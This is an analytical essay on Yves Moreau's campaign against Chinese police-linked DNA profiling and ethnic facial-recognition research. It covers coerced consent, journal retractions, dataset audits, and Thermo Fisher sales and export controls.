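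The same method led Moreau to reject a stronger accusation. In 2021, Reuters reports linked BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, to the Chinese military. He searched for papers with authors from both and found 25 among 6,935 BGI papers, or 0.4%. Most were ordinary medical research with doctors at military hospitals. Only two worried him, both on adaptation to high altitude, which matters to the army because Han soldiers get sick on the Tibetan plateau. He concludes that this is not evidence of a large-scale, structured collaboration, and calls the claim that BGI developed its prenatal test with the military "a stretch". Secret work would not appear in such a count, so he has shown that the evidence is weak but has not ruled out a link.

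Moreau confirmed that a BGI subsidiary had done forensic DNA profiling in Xinjiang, although the American companies Thermo Fisher and Promega seemed at least as important there. He also considers BGI's sequencing services an unacceptable privacy risk. A display photographed in Shenzhen in 2017 showed 1.99 million samples in the global database for BGI's prenatal test and 1.77 million in the Chinese one, which suggests that researchers in China could access foreign customers' data. But he has seen no substantial evidence that the Chinese authorities collect foreigners' DNA for policing or mass surveillance.

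### When nobody can say no

Moreau judges police-linked DNA research by four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, sharing burdens fairly and respecting autonomy. He argues that researchers who work with the police on a persecuted group know there is a serious risk of harm, even if the study itself injures nobody. He is unsure whether the work does good, because the police use the databases both to catch criminals and to control populations. He says little about fairness beyond stating the principle, but it readily applies here, since Uyghurs and Tibetans supply the samples and carry the risk while much of the benefit goes to the force that persecutes them.

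Moreau's case is strongest on autonomy. Researchers normally show that they respected it by producing a signed consent form. A signature is evidence of agreement only if unwilling people would have refused to sign. Where refusal is dangerous, unwilling people sign too, so the form does not show who agreed. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist whom the authorities held in a camp for more than a year, recalled that during a compulsory examination he signed a statement that he was giving blood voluntarily. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Precious DNA* quotes him as saying that "nobody says 'no'", even outside prison, because people fear arrest.

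A 2018 study of four populations in Xinjiang shows how little outsiders can learn from a published consent statement. In *Author Correction*, Zhan, Adnan and colleagues (2022) disclosed that they had not obtained consent to publish the participants' genetic data. Two years later the editors learned that a police officer may have been part of the team that collected the blood. They retracted the paper, and two authors disagreed with the retraction, according to Zhan, Adnan and colleagues (2024) in *Retraction Note*. Nobody has shown that any participant wanted to refuse, but a participant who did may have had to say so in front of an officer.

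Moreau extends the doubt to every Chinese study that involves the police, including studies of the Han majority. He asks how anyone can trust the police outside Xinjiang and Tibet while they are building a database of the entire male population. His doubt is reasonable, since that campaign also takes DNA from men who are not suspected of any crime. Studies of Han people have also had problems with consent. *Retraction* (2024), a notice in *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, withdrew a study of five Han populations because the consent documents did not match the research.

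The danger of refusing to give DNA differs greatly between a Uyghur in Xinjiang and a Han volunteer in a university laboratory, so doubt about consent should vary too. In Xinjiang and Tibet, police involvement is close to decisive evidence against free consent. Elsewhere it justifies asking who collected the samples and whether anyone declined, and a study could still be acceptable if the answers are good. Moreau has said that any DNA profiling study of any Chinese population is potentially toxic and should not be published, though he called this a provocation to start a debate. Ed Gerstner of the publisher Springer Nature replied that each paper deserves assessment on its own merits, whatever its country of origin. He is right to object to a rule covering a whole country, but a rule about police involvement would not be a boycott of China.

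### What forensic genetics is good for

DNA profiling helps the police catch criminals, as Moreau accepts. It has also cleared innocent people and can identify the dead. The South China Morning Post reports that Liu Chao, a police scientist in Guangzhou, is credited with raising the success rate for analysing DNA from decomposing bodies from 52% to over 96%. The publisher Elsevier was investigating two of his papers, among others, so the same laboratory can produce both valuable work and research based on doubtful consent.

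Y-chromosome data can even protect a minority. Schiermeier (2021), in *Forensic database challenged over ethics of DNA holdings*, recounts that after a 16-year-old girl was raped and murdered in the Dutch village of Kollum in 1999, some people blamed Iraqi or Afghan asylum seekers, and the prosecutor turned to a new database of Y profiles. Police found the killer, a local farmer, in 2012 after asking men in the area for voluntary samples. The case is a good argument for forensic genetics but not for compulsory collection.

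A more difficult objection is that excluding minorities from genetic data makes forensic estimates less accurate. Suppose one man in 100 in a minority has a certain Y profile, but only one in 10,000 in the majority. An expert with no data on the minority might tell a court that the profile occurs in one man in 10,000. If 20,000 minority men live in the area, about 200 of them have it, but the expert's figure implies only two. A match would then make an innocent suspect look far more guilty than it should. For this reason, even where D'Amato and colleagues consider a retraction ethically warranted, they warn that removing data can make minorities more vulnerable in court.

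This objection strongly supports having data on Uyghurs, but it gives less support to keeping data that the police may have taken by force. More accurate statistics help a defendant only if the court is willing to weigh them, and a Uyghur in Xinjiang cannot count on that. Uyghurs living abroad could give samples freely, though those samples may not represent the whole population. D'Amato and colleagues recommend weighing the risks and benefits of each doubtful dataset and asking the minority's own representatives to agree to its being kept, but Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no independent organisation that could safely refuse.

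## What he asks of researchers, publishers and governments, and what has followed

Moreau argues that if people in Xinjiang cannot safely refuse to give facial images or blood samples, others have to refuse for them. He asks this of researchers, journals, equipment suppliers and governments, and journals have so far done the most in response.

### Researchers and universities

Moreau asks anyone who works with biometric data to treat the work as human-subjects research, to think about misuse before starting, and to turn down some projects. He told the Internet Health Report that tech people have "quite an amazing superpower" because they can leave and look for another job. He added that colleagues quite often agree there is a problem when someone explains it calmly and politely. Talking to colleagues is probably the more useful advice, since a doctoral student whose visa depends on a supervisor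 cannot easily leave.

Human Rights Watch, with which he has worked since 2017, wants scientists to refuse to cooperate with any police force proven to violate human rights, the Chinese police in particular. This is hard to apply because no neutral body keeps a list of such forces. Government sanctions are a rough substitute, and an editor can now check them in minutes. In 2020 a Springer Nature journal retracted a DNA study of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and Hui. Three of its authors belonged to the police bureau of Karamay in Xinjiang. Retraction Watch noted that the United States had sanctioned that bureau in October 2019.

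Universities can screen whole collaborations. Moreau's university, KU Leuven, has an ethics committee on dual use, military use and misuse of research, which checks new partnerships for human rights risks. According to KU Leuven's *International Cooperation* (2024), the university ruled out new collaborations with Israeli government entities and suspended joint teaching with Israeli universities, but still considered other collaborations with Israeli partners. There is no sign that Moreau designed this policy, but it does roughly what he asks, because the committee considers who the partner is and what they might do with the results, as well as consent forms.

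Moreau doubts that committees and forms are enough, and in the abstract of a talk called *Ethics is not a checkbox exercise* he argues that engineers also need to change their culture. An engineer himself, he teaches ethics. He had expected his students to be dismissive, but said on the Einstein Foundation podcast that over six or seven years he found them "really, really engaged". His background probably helps, because students cannot dismiss him as someone who doesn't understand the technology. Still, their engagement is his own impression, and nobody knows whether they later refuse any work on ethical grounds. Moreau says that scientists now talk about ethics much more than they used to, but he is less sure that they behave much better.

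The same abstract mentions "important contradictions" in how Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, handles dual-use research. One is that the programme is meant for civilian research, but a project can qualify on its civilian purpose and still produce something an army wants, like the start-up's technology that could serve both self-driving cars and drones. Members of the European Parliament counted 130 Horizon Europe projects with Israeli partners in the year after 7 October 2023, worth about $147 million, and asked whether the European Commission had assessed the military risk.

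The Commission now plans to resolve the contradiction by dropping the restriction. Middle East Eye reports that the next programme, which starts in 2028, will devote a section to military research, and that the other sections will no longer exclude a project just because its results have both civilian and military uses. This would make the policy more consistent, but it would also remove one of the few points at which a reviewer could stop a project because of its likely use.

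### From complaint to retraction

Anyone can complain about a published paper, normally to the journal's editor. The editor or the publisher checks the complaint against the journal's standards and asks the authors for their consent forms and ethical approval. They may also contact the ethics committee that gave it. They can then clear the paper, correct it, attach an expression of concern or retract it.

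Moreau periodically runs an automated search for suspect papers. In early 2021 it found 18 in *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, a Wiley journal that had mostly published medical research. The Intercept's *Mass Resignations at Scientific Journal Over Ethically Fraught China Genetics Papers* (2021) uses emails to reconstruct what followed. In March, Moreau wrote to the editor-in-chief, Suzanne Hart, and pointed out that since its founding in 2013 the journal had published only two forensic genetics studies from outside China. He suspected that researchers had chosen it because such papers would get through there. Hart replied the next day that she was looking into it, and then he heard nothing for months.

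In June he wrote to the whole editorial board. Several members said they had not known that the journal had published these papers. Hart explained that there had been a death in her family and that a message to Moreau had got stuck in her outbox. After a few more weeks without a decision, board members began to resign, and eight of the 25 eventually left. Another member, Joris Veltman, stayed on to press for scrutiny and wrote to Wiley's management on 7 July. Wiley's head of research integrity answered that an investigation would begin immediately.

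Moreau gave Radio Free Asia a fairly charitable explanation. He said that only three scientists were handling about 500 articles a year, and that they may not have realised that papers like these feed into police expertise. This explains the papers' acceptance better than it explains the silence afterwards.

In August 2021 Wiley expected the investigation to continue into September. The journal retracted the 18 papers in February 2024, almost three years after the first complaint. One of them, a study of 58 DNA markers in Tibetans, had appeared on 25 February 2021. According to its *Retraction* notice, the reviewers found inconsistencies between the consent documents and the research, and the documents were too vague to settle the matter. The journal also withdrew the data, because the participants had not agreed to have it shared publicly.

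The resignations and Veltman's email seem to have started the investigation, but it was still slow. PLOS ONE moved faster in another case, retracting a 2022 study of blood samples from hundreds of Tibetans three months after Moreau complained, according to *Signs of forced consent*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Investigating one paper is less work than investigating 18, but that hardly explains a difference of more than two and a half years. By 2024, Moreau and his group had flagged more than a hundred papers, and at least 70 had been under investigation for over two years. Moreau called the delays "editorial misconduct", while the journals said the cases were complex.

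He suspects that publishers are afraid of losing business in China, though he told Radio Free Asia that he was speculating and had no proof. An episode at Wiley provides some evidence. In September 2020, the editor of another Wiley journal, *Annals of Human Genetics*, resigned after the company declined to publish a letter he had written with Moreau and others, which proposed that journals boycott papers from China. Senior managers had said that the letter could cause problems for Wiley's office in China. This shows that commercial worries influenced one decision, but it is much weaker evidence that they caused the delay over the 18 genetics papers, all of which Wiley eventually retracted.

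### What the totals mean

In 2022 Moreau counted eight retracted papers, seven on DNA profiling and one on ethnic facial recognition, out of about 60 he had challenged at a dozen journals. By 2024 the count was 30, and Moreau puts it at 40 in his current biography. Of the 22 retractions added by 2024, 18 came from *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*. That journal's decision accounts for nearly half of the 40 retractions, so the total is a poor guide to how publishers in general respond to him.

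Some publishers and researchers disagreed with Moreau. MDPI, a large publisher, found no ethical flaws in seven papers from its journal *Genes*. One was about the origins of the Hui, a Muslim minority, and several of its authors worked for an academy under China's Ministry of Justice. Dennis McNevin, an Australian geneticist who co-wrote another paper Moreau had questioned, said it was "not unusual" for police to help with this kind of research. Moreau acknowledges this, but it does not settle whether the police should help with research on people they are persecuting. In 2022 Springer Nature removed the participants' data from McNevin's paper because the researchers had not obtained consent, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

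MDPI did change its rules, however, and since mid-2021 has required extra scrutiny of studies on vulnerable groups. Mind Matters News reports that other journals now warn authors to expect more questions when the police are involved. These changes may well matter more than the retractions, because they take effect before a paper is published. Their effects are also harder to count, since nobody publishes a list of the papers that editors rejected.

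### Why journals retract

Moreau also helped bring about the retraction of a paper on predicting from a face whether someone is a criminal. He does not name the paper, but it is very probably *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, published in the *Journal of Big Data* in 2020. He presumably left it out of his count of eight, since it fits neither category in that count.

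He objects to that paper on scientific grounds. Someone has to label each face in the training data "criminal" or "not criminal", and he asks what they could base the label on. If they use criminal records, the software learns to recognise the kind of people whom the police arrest and the courts convict, rather than a tendency to commit crimes. It could also single out people with a record for the rest of their lives. Hashemi and Hall mention none of these problems in their retraction notice, *Retraction to: J Big Data* (2020). They write that they withdrew the paper because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using human biometric data.

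In nearly all the retractions whose reasons are known, the journal cited missing, late or inconsistent paperwork and did not address the purpose of the research. Moreau told The Intercept that the focus on consent is too narrow, and that the larger question is whether a journal should publish research on vulnerable minorities that involves the authorities persecuting them. Human Rights Watch also wants publishers to reassess hundreds of DNA-profiling papers by asking whether the research does harm and whether it treats people justly, instead of only verifying documents.

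Publishers understandably prefer to rely on documents. An editor can establish that a form is missing, while authors can dispute any prediction of harm, and a publisher that retracts a paper over a prediction has to defend that decision in the next case too. But researchers can learn to produce better forms, and good forms are easiest to get where people are afraid to refuse, so journals are more likely to catch careless research than dangerous research.

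### Starting from the dataset

Moreau's complaints mostly address one paper at a time. In late 2025 Springer Nature instead searched everything it had published for uses of a single dataset. Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, had downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites in 2019, labelled half of the children autistic, and posted the collection on Kaggle, a site for sharing data. Researchers used it to train software to tell autistic children from others. The publisher's integrity team came across the dataset through separate investigations into two papers. It began the wider search after concluding that the dataset was unreliable and that the images had been obtained without consent or ethical approval.

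The search found 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reported that the company would retract all of them and remove all but one, leaving only the title and notice of each removed work visible. By March 2026 it had retracted all 38, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. The company retracted nearly as many publications in a few months as Moreau counts for his whole campaign.

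The method is faster because one finding about a dataset applies to every paper that used it. It would suit DukeMTMC, the withdrawn campus footage that researchers still use, but that case would be harder. Nobody could check whether any child in the autism photographs had autism, so the labels and the results based on them were worthless. The people in the Duke footage are correctly labelled for tracking them between cameras, so a publisher would have to act on grounds of consent alone.

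Copies of the dataset also complicated the audit, as they often do. Kaggle had removed the original by May 2022, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users had posted what looked like replicas. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset, including 25 in IEEE journals, but Springer Nature could retract only the ones it had published.

### Conferences

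Many of the autism papers appeared in computer science journals and conferences. MedicalBrief reports that Tim Kersjes, who led the audit, suggested that people in that field may be less aware of ethics and privacy than those in psychiatry or paediatrics. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, considered a paper that used the DukeMTMC dataset. Four reviewers liked the paper, but a separate ethics review objected that the students recorded had probably not all known about the cameras and were in a weak position to complain to their own university. The conference accepted the paper on condition that the authors remove all results on DukeMTMC, state that the dataset was no longer available and that nobody should use it, and reproduce their findings on other data. The organisers called this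 a "rare and exceptional case". They also urged the authors to write that surveillance is the typical goal of re-identification systems. The authors complied, and the paper appeared.

This was quicker and probably more effective than a retraction, since the results at issue were never published. But the conditions did not cover the re-identification method itself. The organisers acknowledged that such systems often rely on footage of people who have not consented, so the replacement data may have had the same flaw.

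NeurIPS has since set general rules in its *Code of Ethics*. Authors may not use a dataset that its creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise it. Those who create a dataset of real people should ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so", which is a large exception. Surveillance "should not be used to predict protected categories", which seems to cover ethnicity recognition. The conference can reject work that breaks the code.

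Moreau's public demands concern journals much more than conferences, and there is no evidence that he was involved in the 2020 decision or the code. The rules also apply only to NeurIPS. Princeton CITP found papers using DukeMTMC or its derivatives at the equally prestigious CVPR and AAAI, so researchers whom NeurIPS turns away have had other places to publish.

### Suppliers and export controls

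Moreau wants technology companies to be liable when they recklessly supply equipment that is key to human rights abuses. Recklessness is a lower standard than intent. A court would ask whether the supplier ignored obvious warnings, such as an order for 40 DNA sequencers from a region where Moreau would have expected a handful.

Thermo Fisher, the company that received that order, is an example of how much public pressure can achieve without liability. When Human Rights Watch wrote to it in 2017 about DNA collection in Xinjiang, the company replied that it was "not possible" to monitor the use of everything it made. In February 2019 it stopped selling human identification products in the region, after a New York Times investigation and more than a year of questions from Congress and others. According to Human Rights Watch's *Thermo Fisher's Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China* (2019),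 the company attributed the decision to "fact-specific assessments".

The United States then banned sales of American products to most police agencies in Xinjiang, but in June 2021 the New York Times found that Chinese resellers were still supplying the equipment. One firm in the regional capital had just sold $40,563 worth of Thermo Fisher products to the police in the city of Korla, according to a passage quoted in Mind Matters (2021). The police had also signed four agreements with companies selling equipment from Promega, another American supplier. The total was hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Biometric Update's *China easily gets around US biometrics bans in Uyghur region*. Thermo Fisher said it had no record of the transactions, The Intercept (2022) reported. That may well be true, because a manufacturer doesn't necessarily know who buys its products from a reseller.

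Thermo Fisher's sales in Tibet followed a similar course. After reports of mass DNA collection there in 2022, a congressional commission asked the company for a "rigorous review", and Tibetan groups campaigned against the sales. Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024) recounts that in January 2023 the company was still confident that the police were using its products for casework. In mid-2023 it decided to stop the sales. In Axios's *Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet* (2024), a spokesperson said the sales had been consistent with routine forensic work in an area of that size. The police took around a million samples, but the spokesperson's statement could still be true if they got most of their kits elsewhere.

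The ban took effect only on 31 December 2023, and the company said it would "follow controls" like those it had used for Xinjiang, according to Silver (2024), in *Thermo Fisher halts forensic tech sales in Tibet*. Resellers had already got around the Xinjiang controls. The police had also collected most of the known samples by 2022, so the withdrawal probably came too late to prevent much.

Moreau thinks regional withdrawals are inadequate because the police collect DNA throughout China. In *US Company Must Stop Supplying China's Regime DNA Surveillance Tech*, Wang and Moreau (2024) ask Thermo Fisher to have independent auditors check all its clients in China and to publish the findings. Until then, they want it to stop selling human identification products to any Chinese police force, court system or forensic genetics laboratory. They also want the US Commerce Department to extend its export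 controls to this technology, so that the company no longer decides whether to sell it.

A nationwide halt would make resale harder, since a dealer in Xinjiang could no longer get supplies meant for the police in Shanghai. It would also hinder ordinary detective work, including work that clears innocent suspects, and send business to Chinese competitors. Moreau names several that already supply Xinjiang, such as AGCU ScienTech. An embargo could therefore raise the cost of mass collection for a while but is unlikely to stop it. The audits would be the better proposal if the Chinese authorities allowed them, which seems doubtful.

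Besides trade rules, Human Rights Watch wants governments to sanction businesses that recklessly supply genomic surveillance, and to ban biometric collection that is unlawful, unnecessary or disproportionate. The sanctions would be modelled on the Magnitsky Act, an American law for punishing human rights abusers abroad. Courts in Europe and the United States have already set some limits on collection, such as restricting long-term storage of DNA profiles to people arrested for or convicted of a crime. Such limits depend on courts that can overrule the police.

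On the podcast, Moreau said there were signs, which he did not specify, that Xinjiang's plan for a near-universal DNA database "was not carried out as originally planned because of all the pushbacks". If he is right, this would be a larger success than all the retractions combined.

### What a retraction can change

After a paper is retracted, people still know its method, the police still have the samples, and companies still have their own footage. Moreau does not really dispute this. He told Radio Free Asia that he couldn't say his work would help to solve what is happening in Xinjiang.

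Moreau argues that retractions deter other researchers. Scientists find them very embarrassing, so others learn from a retraction that they "will have to pay the price". This is plausible for academics who want a career in international science, and somewhat less so for police officers, although he thinks they value the status of publishing too. But deterrence works best when punishment is likely and quick. An author whose paper stood for three years may already have used it to win a promotion or a grant, and most of the authors whose papers Moreau had flagged by 2024 had not had them retracted. Some may also switch to domestic journals, where outsiders will find it harder to question their work.

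If training on re-identification datasets does not improve tracking, as Wrobel reports, then withdrawing one would probably do little to slow a surveillance company, but it would also harm legitimate research less than the datasets' defenders suppose.

### Blocking research from China

Moreau made his broadest demand in the 2020 boycott letter. In 2021 he told IPVM that "we should block certain types of research from China", meaning research that targets vulnerable groups. In April 2026 he warned the US-China commission against breaking the research enterprise while trying to fix it. These two statements are compatible, because the first concerns the recognition of persecuted minorities and the second concerns medical data. The boycott is much harder to reconcile with the warning, because it would affect a cancer researcher in Wuhan as much as a police geneticist in Urumqi. The cancer researcher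 has no influence over the police and could get into serious trouble for trying to influence them.

His own evidence counts against it, since the few joint papers he found by BGI and the Chinese military were mostly ordinary medical research. His 2026 statement also gives an idea of how much national barriers can limit research. The UK Biobank and the China Kadoorie Biobank each hold health data on about half a million people, but he found 16,446 publications on the first and 551 on the second. He considers China's restrictions on exporting genetic data a key potential reason. The comparison is rough, as he says, and the two projects differ in other ways, but the roughly thirtyfold gap is large enough to take seriously.

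For medical data he prefers controlled access. Researchers log in to a platform that holds the data, and its managers vet them, check their proposals against the permitted purposes and record what they do. This does not fully prevent leaks either. Part of the UK Biobank's data turned up for sale on the Chinese site Alibaba in 2026, and Moreau notes that a determined user could hide individual records inside the results of an analysis. But unlike a boycott, controlled access lets managers refuse a police institute while admitting a hospital from the same city.
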